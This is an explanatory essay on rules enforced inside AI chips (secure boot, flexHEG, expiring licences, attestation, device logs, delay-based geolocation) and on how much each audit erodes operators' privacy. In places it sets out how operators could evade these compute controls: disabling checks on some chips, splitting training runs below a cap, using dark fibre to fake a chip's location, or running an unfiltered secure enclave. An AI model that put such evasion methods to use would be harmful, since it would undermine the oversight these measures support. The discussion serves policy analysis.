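# Do attestation, expiring licences and device logs undo the privacy of rules enforced on AI chips?

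## Rules enforced inside the chip and the audits proposed for them

An AI chip is a data-centre processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that companies and research institutions use to train and run large AI models. A handful of firms design and make nearly all of these chips, and the largest AI developers need hundreds of thousands of them, so governments and researchers see the chip as a convenient place to apply rules about AI. In some proposals, the chips themselves enforce the rules. They would, for example, prevent the operator (the company or institution that runs them) from exceeding a legal limit on the size of a training run. The overseer (the regulator, chip maker or treaty body on whose behalf the rule applies) would then not need to ask what the operator was doing.

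Supporters see a privacy gain in chips that enforce a rule without reporting to anyone. But without reports, the overseer cannot tell whether the rule still holds on any given chip, so designers have proposed audits: signed statements that the chip sends at intervals (attestation), licences that expire, and logs that an inspector can read. These audits could undo some or all of the privacy gain.

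### How a chip can hold its operator to a rule

A server's operator controls most of the software that runs on it, including the operating system, the drivers and every application. Firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it powers on and that controls its basic functions, is harder for the operator to change. A rule written into firmware binds the operator only if the operator cannot load its own firmware, and chip makers already have a way to stop operators from doing so.

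Secure boot lets a chip run only firmware that its maker has signed. The maker signs each version with a secret private key and fixes the matching public key in the chip at manufacture. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. Each time the chip starts, it checks the firmware's signature and halts if the check fails. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the everyday example of the iPhone, whose chip has mechanisms that keep unauthorised applications off the phone.

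A device key is a private key that belongs to one chip and never leaves it. The chip uses it to sign statements about itself, so that people outside the chip can be sure which chip a statement came from. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the chip generate the key pair internally, so that no second copy of the private key exists, and that a registry hold the public key. An operator who managed to read the private key could load it onto another machine and forge the chip's statements.

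Rules about quantities also need a counter that the operator cannot turn back. GPUs already count their operations and memory transfers, but those counters exist for debugging and the user can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues describe a protected version that only goes up and keeps its value when the power is off. Permanent memory is slow and wears out, so the chip cannot save every change. They suggest saving the count about once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough charge to save it again if the chip loses power.

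### One cap, enforced two ways

A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. No chip could enforce a cap at that level from its own counter alone, so the count would have to follow the work from chip to chip. At the peak rate of an H100, the Nvidia chip that most of these papers use as their example, one chip would need roughly 1,600 years to perform 10^26 operations, while 100,000 of them would need less than a week.

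Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose using signed records to count the computation that goes into a model. Whenever one chip passes an intermediate result to another, a secure processor beside it attaches a signed record of the computation behind that result. The processors add up these records as results move between chips, and the final sum is the total for the finished model.

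Under usage reporting, the operator or the chip reports to the overseer what the chip is used for, in this case by sending that total. Existing law relies on a weak version of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Signed receipts would be harder to falsify, and they can contain little detail. Petrie and colleagues show how a processor could reduce a full training history to the single claim that the model with a certain fingerprint took fewer than a given number of operations. Even then, the overseer learns that the model exists and that its training stayed below that number.

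Local enforcement can use the same receipts without sending any to the overseer. Suppose two groups of chips have each put 6 × 10^25 operations into a partial result, and the operator tries to merge the two. The processor adds the receipts, finds that the total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the cap, and blocks the merge. The overseer receives no information about the run or the blocked attempt, and may not know that the operator trains models at all. It can infer only that no run on these chips went over the cap, provided that the check works on every chip.

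Petrie and colleagues see two advantages in local enforcement. The operator need not tell the regulator anything, and the rule stops even someone who does not care about later punishment. They also admit that local enforcement is harder to program than reporting. The regulator has to write code in advance that correctly judges any workload anyone might later run, whereas with reporting the operator can arrange its workload to produce the required proof.

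### The CNAS and flexHEG designs

Much of the later work builds on two designs from 2024. CNAS published the earlier one in January, mainly with export controls in mind. It puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module checks that the firmware is authentic and up to date and, where a licensing scheme applies, that the chip holds a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either check fails, the module stops the chip from operating. One benefit is that operators must install firmware updates and cannot keep an old version to exploit a vulnerability in it.

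In this first design, CNAS wanted the firmware to support remote attestation, so that someone elsewhere could confirm what a chip was running. It also said the scheme would need a way to track who owns each chip and, where required, inspections for tampering. The first design therefore already included two of the three audits discussed here, attestation and expiring licences.

Petrie and colleagues, two of whom worked at the British government research funder ARIA, followed in August 2024 with a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. It relies much more on local enforcement. A secure processor sits between the AI chip and everything else and can read all the traffic in both directions. A sealed enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor. In one version, a mesh of fine conductors runs through the enclosure. Cutting the mesh changes an electrical reading, which triggers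 the system to wipe its secrets and blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

The rules can change after sale, but only when a set number of authorised parties sign the update, for instance five governments out of seven. Chips would have to take an update every three months or so to keep running. To prevent this requirement from being used to impose ever stricter rules, the designers suggest that an owner could always fall back to one permanently approved minimal rule, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. They also intend the chip to work in a facility with no network connection and to send out nothing that its owner has not reviewed. Much of the case for the chip's privacy depends on these two features.

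Later work by the group behind flexHEG is more cautious about enforcement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) renames the secure processor a "guarantee processor" and emphasises its use for proving claims about a device, with enforcement of a ruleset as an option. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes lighter variants that retrofit existing hardware or change only firmware or software. According to Ansari, the group now thinks fully automatic compliance checking on the device is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

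### How far the mechanisms have got

O'Gara and colleagues reported on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They found that most of the parts are already in commercial use, but in products built for a different purpose. Chip security has mainly protected the user's data from outsiders. When a chip enforces rules on its user, the user is the suspected attacker, has physical access to the chip, and may have a state's budget. Much of the research on physical protection also concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to release that heat while still keeping probes out. They call the research on licensing for AI chips in particular nascent.

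Ansari gives the more recent picture. His taxonomy of April 2026 sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" means that engineering remains but no basic research. "Requires R&D" covers ideas that are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear route to being built. These are the ratings that bear most on local enforcement and its audits:

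| Mechanism | What it would do | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip compute metering | Count operations in a way the operator cannot alter | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switch | Halt the chip when its authorisation runs out | Requires R&D |
| flexHEG verifiable claims | Produce signed records of what a chip did | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation | Confirm a chip's state from a distance | Near-term on existing commercial hardware; requires R&D against a state with physical access |
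| Proof of training | Let inspectors check a run against logged snapshots | Requires R&D |
| Physical inspection | Send people to look | Currently deployable |

The ratings come from a review of published work, so they would not reflect unpublished progress inside a chip company. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more conservative view. The 20 entries also overlap. One off-switch design appears under metering, attestation and enforcement. The attestation entry is largely about licences, although licences and attestations are different messages sent in opposite directions.

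The hardware needed to enforce rules inside the chip is still at the research stage. In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms could close the gaps with 18 months to four years of serious effort, and the short end of that range has passed. Nvidia's H100 already has secure boot, attestation and keys fused in at manufacture, but Nvidia built these for cloud customers who share machines. Ansari cites an assessment by RAND, an American research organisation, that they do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

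### Why a silent chip needs an audit

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 chips under the cap and pays a laboratory to disable the check on 500 of them. The overseer receives nothing from those chips either before or after the change, so it cannot tell from outside whether their checks still work.

Usage reporting can also be tampered with, but the cheat has to keep producing plausible reports, any of which could expose the cheating. With a chip that enforces rules without reporting, the cheat has nothing further to do once the attack succeeds. O'Gara and colleagues also point out that where a rule limits how many chips may work together, compromising a few devices could be enough to connect clusters that are supposed to be separate.

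A self-destructing enclosure only partly closes the gap, because a successful attack is one that doesn't trigger it. Petrie and colleagues say it is unclear whether states can defeat the best enclosures now on sale. One of their design goals is that outsiders can verify the system's integrity, and they suggest random inspections as a complement. Ansari would accept tamper evidence, modelled on nuclear inspections, where an attack need only leave a trace that someone can find later. Finding that trace requires either an inspection or data sent by the chip.

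O'Gara and colleagues borrow a distinction between covert adversaries, who will spend heavily to defeat a mechanism but want to avoid being caught, and open adversaries, who do not mind being caught. An audit that only detects tampering can deter covert adversaries. It helps against open ones only if detection has consequences, such as losing the right to use the chip. Proposals for local enforcement include three additions of this sort, which make it a hybrid.

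Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it runs. The chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware and signs it with the device key. A verifier (the overseer or someone acting for it) then checks the signed fingerprint against the expected values. Each attestation describes the chip at one moment, so the audit version repeats it on a schedule or on demand.

An offline licence is a signed permission to run a chip for a limited time or amount of computation. Without a valid licence, the chip stops or slows down. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each hold an allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives, and falls by one with every operation. At zero, the circuit halts the part of the chip it controls.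 To renew the allowance, the circuit issues a new random number and the authoriser signs a licence that works only for that number, so the licence can't be reused. The licence is called "offline" because these messages can be carried by hand on a storage device. Intel already sells licences that unlock features on some of its processors.

A device log is a record, kept on the chip or beside it, that someone can read later. Unlike telemetry, which continuously sends out measurements such as power draw and temperature, a log doesn't require any data to leave the site while the chip is running. In one scheme that Ansari describes, firmware periodically saves a snapshot of the model in training and computes a short cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint serves as a commitment, which means that it prevents the operator from substituting a different snapshot later without revealing what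 the original contains. Inspectors then check the logs of a sample of chips against the training run the developer declared.

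## The privacy argument for local enforcement

Attestations, licences and logs all send or store information that a purely local rule would not need. How much that matters depends on why anyone expected local enforcement to protect privacy in the first place. Its supporters seldom spell the reasoning out, but it comes to this:

1. Usage reports expose things that operators and their customers may rightly keep private.
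2. Local enforcement serves the purpose of a rule without those reports.
3. If nobody collects the data, nobody can leak it, demand it in court or reuse it for another purpose.

So local enforcement is better for privacy than usage reporting.

O'Gara and colleagues come closest to making this argument. They suggest chips that block violations of agreed rules as an alternative to chips that share information with regulators, since less data would be shared and so less could leak. Petrie and colleagues share this view. In their design, nearly all the necessary traffic goes from the regulator to the chip, as firmware updates that the owner could compile from public source code.

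Others make a looser claim about hardware mechanisms in general, including ones that report a little information. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) presents them as an alternative to both blanket export controls and privacy-invading oversight. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, see them as a way to resolve the conflict between spreading AI widely and keeping it secure.

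*Memo* (2024), a short unsigned outline of the flexHEG idea, makes the boldest version of the argument. It claims that checking compliance on the chip removes the need for chip registries (central lists of who holds which chip), geolocation and even human inspections. Yet it also lists licences that must be current, periodic firmware updates and an optional way for chips to prove their location using satellites. It also requires that nobody, however sophisticated, can get round the check without permanently disabling the chip, which is a very demanding condition.

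*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, published in April 2025, eight months after the memo, gives up most of the privacy claim. It describes an original vision in which no authority would need to know who owned each chip or where it was, but considers this infeasible, at least for early versions. Until the chips had been widely used, nobody could justifiably trust the enclosure, the checking code and the update process to be almost flawless, so inspectors would have to visit some of the chips. To find them, inspectors would need a registry of owners and locations. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would also register chip factories and data centres, and track chips through the supply chain.

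### Whose privacy is at stake

In the flexHEG papers, "privacy" mostly means protecting trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne want developers to be able to give guarantees about their work without revealing proprietary information about how they build models. This is a reasonable aim, but it isn't a civil liberty, which would protect people from the state. Bank supervisors and drug regulators routinely read companies' confidential records, under a duty not to pass them on. If only a developer's secrets are at stake, it may be enough to let only a few officials read the usage reports.

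A better argument for corporate secrecy concerns safety. O'Gara and colleagues point out that leaks could let rivals copy a breakthrough, and that even the fear of leaks could push developers to move faster and take less care. They add that governments and militaries also run AI chips and have secrets that foreign spies already pursue. These reasons would hold even if companies had no claim to privacy.

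Customers who rent chips from a cloud company have a stronger claim to privacy, because a report on those chips can expose people who have never dealt with the overseer, such as patients whose records a hospital processes there. A report of the total number of operations contains nothing about patients. Their data is at risk when a rule depends on content, such as a ban on training with certain material, or when a report is detailed enough to show which customer ran what and when.

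Researchers have an interest in free inquiry, and a researcher may drop unpopular experiments if she knows an official will see a list of them. Local enforcement removes the need for that list, but the chip may block an experiment, which is worse for inquiry than an official knowing about it.

Reports can expose things worth protecting, but how serious that is depends on the rule. O'Gara and colleagues cite figures showing that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and only a handful of developers work at the frontier. If rules cover only those developers and only count operations, the secrets at risk are mostly corporate. Ansari repeats a warning from the researchers Heim, Anderljung and Belfield that intrusive compute governance could infringe civil liberties. The warning applies most strongly if the rules spread to smaller users or begin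 to examine what people compute.

### What a chip cannot judge alone

Local enforcement can replace reports only if the chip can distinguish permitted work from forbidden work, and often it can't. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of chips that search a computer system for vulnerabilities. The computation may be the same whether the user intends to fix them or exploit them. The paper also expresses doubt that anyone can yet define "safe" precisely enough for a chip to test a frontier model against the definition while the operator is trying to cheat. When the chip can't make this distinction, the authorities need information from another source.

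Even the cap on training has this problem. In a mixture of experts, several neural networks, called experts, each learn to handle a share of the inputs, and the system routes each input to one or more of them. An operator could train each expert in a separate run below the cap and join them afterwards, and no chip would have detected a violation. The report offers two remedies. The cap could be set low enough to account for this, since smaller experts make a weaker system. Or developers could report basic facts about their runs and the intended use of each model, so that a regulator could look for many similar runs happening at the same time. But a lower cap blocks more innocent work, and reporting brings back some of the disclosure that local enforcement was meant to replace.

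None of this involves tampering, which the overseer also could not see. Local enforcement can therefore replace usage reporting only for simple rules on chips that nobody has compromised.

### Data that stays on the chip

An overseer cannot leak a file it never had, so avoiding the extra copy is a real gain for privacy. O'Gara and colleagues note that sharing data with a government agency makes a leak more likely, and that an agency monitoring AI chips would itself attract attackers.

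But the operator can hold a copy too. To enforce a cap, the chips have to keep counts and signed receipts, which together form a trustworthy history of the operator's work that might not otherwise exist. A court could order the operator to produce this history, as courts order companies to produce their accounts. The third premise is true of data that nobody records, but local enforcement gives weaker protection because it records some data and keeps it with the operator.

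The chip also has to examine far more than it records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the flexHEG processor as one that "watches every instruction and data transfer". If nothing leaves the enclosure, this is still private in one important sense, because no person learns anything, and most of the harm from surveillance, from blackmail to prosecution, requires someone to learn what was found. An inspection that covers everything but produces only a yes or no, then discards the data, is much less threatening than a partial inspection whose findings reach an official.

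This privacy depends on the firmware staying as it is, because a processor that can already read everything needs only an update to start sending it. Critics of Apple's 2021 plan to check photographs on people's own phones made much the same objection. The original flexHEG plan addressed this risk by permanently limiting future updates, so that no later rule could require reports. The 2025 report describes this as most likely infeasible in early versions, because designers would have to define "phoning home" in a formal language and enforce the definition with a layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. It adds that the people with the power to set rules might not choose to limit their own power.

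Wide access is also a risk, because the more the secure processor can read, the more an attacker gains by breaking into it. O'Gara and colleagues say it is unclear whether the processor could work using only performance counters, which record how hard parts of the chip are working, or would need to read an application's memory. An inspection that reads only what the rule requires is more private than one that reads everything, even if neither sends anything out.

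### Information and control

Imagine two chips. One blocks forbidden work and sends no message to anyone. The other blocks nothing and reports every computation to the overseer.

A chip that only reports keeps its operator under constant surveillance but doesn't limit what they can do. A chip that only blocks gives the overseer no information but a great deal of power, because whoever writes its rules decides what the operator can compute. People who call a governed chip "spyware" object to the flow of information, while people who call it a "kill switch" object to the control. Either objection, or both, can apply to a given chip.

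Computer security has long distinguished confidentiality, which means that outsiders cannot read a system's data, from availability, which means that the system works when its owner needs it. The reporting chip fails on confidentiality and the blocking chip fails on availability. Dalrymple, who is known as davidad and came up with the flexHEG concept, lists both among its requirements, along with integrity (nobody can secretly alter the system) and the absence of any covert channel for surveillance.

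Surveillance and misuse of control also require different safeguards. Letting an owner review every outgoing message gives some protection against surveillance, but it doesn't prevent a rule from stopping the chip. If five governments out of seven must sign each new rule, no single government can misuse its control, but five could still sign a rule that demands more data.

Whoever controls a chip can also use that control to extract information. A location check, the subject of the US Chip Security Act, reveals roughly where a chip is and leaves it running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that if a chip shuts down unless a trusted server answers its signal, whoever runs the server could disable a particular chip by not answering it. Anonymous signals would stop the operator from singling out a chip, but the operator could then answer only the chips that identify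 themselves. Similarly, Petrie and colleagues promise that no data leaves without the owner's permission, but the owner has little choice if the chip stops working when they refuse.

The 2025 report treats the power to set rules as a serious drawback of local enforcement. According to the report, local rules may be both more secure and more private than verification, but whoever sets them can "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use the chips. A chip that only verifies claims would give states no new coercive power. The report concludes that the best way to keep to the spirit of the original vision is probably to build chips for verification, perhaps with voluntary commitments by owners, and to leave out forced updates. It thus moves from a blocking chip, first favoured for its privacy, towards a reporting chip that sends only what its owner decides to send, though a government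 could still compel that decision by law.

### Three ways an audit can erode the argument

An audit could weaken the case for local enforcement by disclosing more information, making the operator dependent on the overseer, or making later expansion easier. A feature can cause one of these problems without causing another.

An audit discloses something if anyone learns a fact about the operator, the chips or the work that the local rule alone would have kept from them. It matters whether the recipient is a chip maker, a domestic regulator or a foreign government, and what they can work out from the pattern of messages. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that the timing and volume of traffic can identify users even when the content is encrypted.

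Dependence means the operator needs something from the overseer to keep working. Licences are the clearest case, because the licensor can refuse to renew them. The operator is more dependent the more often it has to ask, the less time the chip runs without an answer, and the less the chip can do once that time runs out. A chip that falls back to small-scale work leaves its owner much less exposed than one that turns off.

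Expansion is the hardest to measure because the harm lies in the future. An audit may introduce a channel, an identifier, a registry or a legal duty that makes the next demand easier. Function creep starts this way. For example, a registry meant to guide inspectors could later help a tax office or an intelligence agency. A reasonable way to judge the risk is to ask what a wider use would require. A use that needs new hardware would take years, and one that needs several rival governments to agree might never happen, but one that needs only a firmware update from a single company could begin overnight.

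Local enforcement does not itself pass all three tests. The compulsory firmware updates in the flexHEG design disclose nothing, but they make the operator dependent on whoever signs them, and they are the obvious way to add reporting later. An audit should be judged only on what it adds to a design like this one. Comparing audits with a chip that discloses nothing and can never be updated, which nobody is seriously proposing to build, makes them look worse than they are.

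### Whether a modest audit could protect privacy

Supporters of audits reply that an overseer who cannot check a rule may reject local enforcement altogether and demand full reports. A chip that reports nothing would then protect nobody's privacy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a paper on recognising training runs from hardware measurements, argues that governments are more likely to adopt measures that resist evasion and also preserve the privacy of those who obey the law. A chip that reports nothing preserves that privacy, but the overseer cannot confirm that it resists evasion.

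A little arithmetic shows what the reply needs. Let *F* be the amount that full reporting would disclose and *h* the smaller amount that an audited chip would disclose. Let *p* be the chance that the overseer accepts a silent chip and *q* the higher chance that it accepts an audited one. If the overseer always falls back on full reporting, proposing the silent chip leads to an expected disclosure of (1 − *p*)*F*. Proposing the audited chip leads to *qh* + (1 − *q*)*F*. The audited chip is better for privacy when

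*h*/*F* < 1 − *p*/*q*.

If the silent chip had a 20% chance of being accepted and the audited chip an 80% chance (both figures are made up), the audited chip would protect privacy better as long as its audit disclosed less than three-quarters of what full reporting would. So when the silent chip is unlikely to be accepted, even a fairly revealing audit is better for privacy.

The formula leaves out dependence and treats *h* as fixed, although an audit may well expand. More importantly, it assumes that the alternative is full reporting. The flexHEG report openly makes a similar assumption. Its whole proposal supposes that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that states which came to believe this would probably impose some kind of oversight anyway. The reply is strong under those conditions. It is much weaker where the alternative is the kind of self-reported figure that existing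 law has relied on, or no rule at all, because an audited chip could easily disclose more than what it replaced.

Operators and the public also influence whether a design succeeds. O'Gara and colleagues and CNAS both cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s. It had a back door that let government agencies listen to calls once they had established their authority to do so. This power was limited, at least on paper, but people objected to the threat to privacy and to technical weaknesses that could have led to leaks, and the chip was never widely used.

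Gloria Z, who wrote her essay during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and speaks for herself, suggests that we may not have to choose between privacy and verifiability. She worries about people who would accept mass surveillance as a "freedom tax" for safety. She proposes checking how a system handles data without inspecting the data itself. The operator would run its AI models inside trusted execution environments, isolated parts of a chip whose contents the operator cannot read. The software there would have to pass every request through safety filters and access controls. Through attestation, an auditor could confirm that the chip was running code the auditor had reviewed, and so learn that the filters were in place without seeing anyone's conversations. Companies including Apple and Google already use this approach to convince customers that the company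 cannot read their data, so there is a commercial reason to improve it. An auditor could also use it to check that a government was not using AI to spy on people.

Gloria Z also acknowledges that each attestation covers only one isolated environment, so the operator could start a second one on the same machine with no filters. By her estimate, an operator who diverted 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could perform 10^24 operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty. To rule that out, an auditor has to account for everything the data centre computes. She suggests combining measurements of power and network traffic with random challenges and repeated computations. She hopes that these would preserve privacy too, but doesn't know how much detail the measurements could give. On-chip counters would be more precise, but researchers have already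 shown that they can reveal secrets from inside a protected environment.

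## What a chip reveals through periodic attestation

An attestation confirms which firmware a chip runs and contains nothing about the operator's work. In the usual form of the protocol, however, it also identifies the chip, so a verifier who collects attestations for months can work out when and where the operator runs its chips.

### One attestation, step by step

Nvidia already offers attestation as part of confidential computing, which lets customers process sensitive data on a cloud company's machines without the company seeing it. A question on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists the attestation steps for Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100.

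The verifier picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server that holds the GPU. The chip has to sign this number along with its answer, so the operator can't save today's answer and resend it next month after changing the firmware.

On the server, the driver passes the request to a small processor that manages the rest of the GPU. This processor returns measurements, which are fingerprints of the driver and of the vBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. The GPU signs the measurements and the nonce with its device key.

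The verifier still has to check that that key belongs to a real Nvidia chip. It requests the GPU's certificate, a signed statement that ties the key to the chip. A chain of certificates links this one to Nvidia's root certificate, and each is signed by the one above it. The verifier checks these signatures and whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, as Nvidia might if someone had extracted a key.

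Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for those versions of the driver and firmware. The chip passes if they all match. Changing a single byte of the firmware would change its fingerprint and make the chip fail, unless the operator had also compromised the part of the chip that takes the measurements.

### What the verifier learns

The verifier gets more than a pass or fail. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every field in the result. For each GPU, version 3.0 of the format gives the hardware model, the driver and vBIOS versions, whether secure boot and the debugging features are on, whether the measurements match, and a "universal entity ID" for that device. An optional field identifies the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the switches that join GPUs into a fast cluster, so it could show how the operator has wired its machines. No field covers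 the model being trained, the data, the customer or the number of operations.

An overseer has good reasons to want most of this. The firmware version shows whether the chip has the current rule, and the identity shows that 10,000 answers came from 10,000 different chips. But the same information could help an attacker, because an old firmware version shows which known vulnerabilities still work on the chip.

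The verifier also learns things that the protocol wasn't designed to disclose. It can record when each message arrives over the internet and from which network address. One such record reveals little, but if 10,000 chips attest once a day, the verifier collects 3.65 million records a year. From these it can work out when a data centre opened, how fast it grew, which chips moved to another site and when part of the building went offline.

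The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) gives an idea of how much identifiers and addresses reveal together. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported finding more than 12,000 GPUs through monitoring tools that their operators had left open to the internet. The GPUs were behind about 2,000 public addresses with ties to nearly 300 organisations. Lava cautioned that an address doesn't prove where a machine is, because traffic can pass through a proxy in another country. The monitoring tools also showed how busy each GPU was. An attestation doesn't show that, but one sent over the internet gives the verifier the same pairing of device and address.

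How much the timing of attestations reveals depends on what triggers them. In confidential computing, a customer checks a GPU before sending it sensitive data, so a burst of attestations suggests that new jobs are starting. If audits run on a fixed schedule, their timing shows only that the chip was on and reachable.

A missed attestation is harder to interpret because the cause could be maintenance, a network fault, a sale or tampering. Chips also can't respond while in transit, which is why Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warns that remote location checks show little during shipping and warehousing. The operator has to explain the gap to clear itself, and a repair record or a customer's schedule may reveal more than the attestation would have.

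Operators could hide some of the incidental information by collecting the replies on one machine and forwarding them once a day. The overseer would then see one address for the whole company and no times within the day. But it would also know only that each chip ran approved firmware at some moment that day. Staff could also carry the challenges and replies on a storage device, since the nonce proves only that the reply came after the challenge.

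### Nvidia's remote service and the local alternatives

Nvidia runs a cloud service that acts as the verifier. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and Nvidia, describe how the service receives the GPU's report, fetches the reference values, checks the certificates, compares the measurements and returns a signed result. Nvidia recommends this option on security grounds, and titles its guide *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*.

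According to the privacy notice in Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service, the company collects IP addresses, the GPU's unique identity and the certificates that identify it. Nvidia uses them to provide the service and for "security, debugging, and troubleshooting purposes", and deletes them when it no longer needs them for those purposes. The notice gives no fixed retention period, and Nvidia could cite "security" to keep the records for a long time.

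Switching to another company's verifier may not stop Nvidia from receiving the GPU's evidence. Intel's attestation service, for example, checks the server's main processor itself but sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia.

An operator can also run a verifier on its own machines, but according to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the verifier still relies on Nvidia's cloud for reference values and certificate checks. The request for reference values reveals little. In an example in *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, on an Internet Engineering Task Force wiki, the request for a network card specifies the product and its firmware version, a combination that many machines share.

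The certificate check reveals more. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, each query includes an identifier for the certificate being checked. A GPU's own certificate is unique to it, so a query about that certificate shows Nvidia that someone at a particular address is checking that GPU at that moment. *GPU Claims* describes these checks as covering every certificate in the GPU's chain. An operator that verifies its GPUs in-house therefore keeps the measurements private but can still disclose the GPU's identity and the time and address of the check. The operator could send fewer queries by storing the responses. In Nvidia's sample exchange, which concerns a certificate for reference values, the response is valid for 24 hours.

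Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which is for sites with no internet connection. It runs on the customer's premises and stores copies of the reference values and certificate statuses. Customers need an agreement with Nvidia to get it.

| Where the check runs | What reaches Nvidia | What the overseer can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's remote service | Identity, certificates, measurements and IP address at each attestation | Nvidia's signature on the result |
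| Operator's local verifier | Firmware versions, certificate identifiers and IP address whenever the verifier needs fresh data | The operator's word, or the chip's own signed evidence if the operator passes it on |
| Trust Outpost | Possibly the same identifiers when the stored copies need updating, but no query for each attestation | As for the local verifier |

The local options suit an operator who wants to check its own chips. In an audit, the overseer is checking the operator, so it can't rely on the operator's word. If the operator forwards the chip's signed evidence, the overseer can check it directly, but the overseer then sees the identities that Nvidia would otherwise have seen.

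Nvidia's *Introduction* to its attestation interfaces explains that each request produces one overall result and a separate record for each device. The overall result contains only a fingerprint of those records, which acts as a commitment to them. As a compromise, an operator could show the overseer the overall result and withhold the records unless a dispute arose. Nvidia would still see the records if its service did the checking. The overseer also couldn't tell from the overall results whether two passes came from the same chips.

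### Location from signal delay

An overseer who worries about smuggling also wants to know where a chip is. The chip's network address is weak evidence of its location, but timing an attestation gives better evidence.

A landmark, which is a server in a known place, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. The signal has to travel there and back, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

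Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. Measurements from several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must be in the area where they all overlap.

The operator can delay a reply or send it by a longer route, but this only enlarges the circles. The operator can't make the reply arrive faster than light could carry it, or prepare it in advance, because the challenge is random. Suppose a company claims that a chip is in Singapore, but it is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. The chip can't answer a landmark in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds by fibre. If the operator slows the replies to every landmark, the area where the chip could be may grow to cover the whole globe. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that this would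 itself look suspicious.

This argument depends on the device key staying in the chip, because a computer in Singapore with a stolen key would answer on time. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel respond to this threat by identifying GPUs from physical features of the hardware instead of keys.

The size of the circle also depends on the speed the verifier assumes. To set a limit that nobody can beat, the verifier has to use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which widens the circle for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km. Internet traffic is much slower because it takes detours and waits in queues. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that honest chips might fail to prove they were close enough in more than half of cases.

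Designers therefore calibrate the check against ordinary internet delays. An unsigned design memo, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes having the landmarks time signals to one another and setting the limit so that about 95% of their measurements fall within it. This shrinks the circles, but the limit then depends on ordinary network delays as well as physics. IAPS warns that an operator with dark fibre, a spare cable that carries none of the usual traffic, could send replies faster than ordinary internet traffic travels and make a chip look closer than it is. According to the memo, though, this would take money and expertise, and other network data might expose it.

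Timing from the chip's side has another weakness. In the Semiconductor Engineering article *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip security company Rambus says that a private data centre could impersonate the servers a chip uses to find its position. The servers therefore have to prove their identity too.

### Why the accuracy figures differ

Most published figures for the accuracy of these checks range from 20 to 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives 20 miles as the accuracy "at best". It takes the figure from the website Tech Times, which attributes it to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

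The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says the method places a chip within about 50 miles. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median error of about 60 miles. The 60-mile figure probably comes from a 2022 study by Kohls and Diaz, which the unsigned memo cites as finding a median error below 100 km (62 miles).

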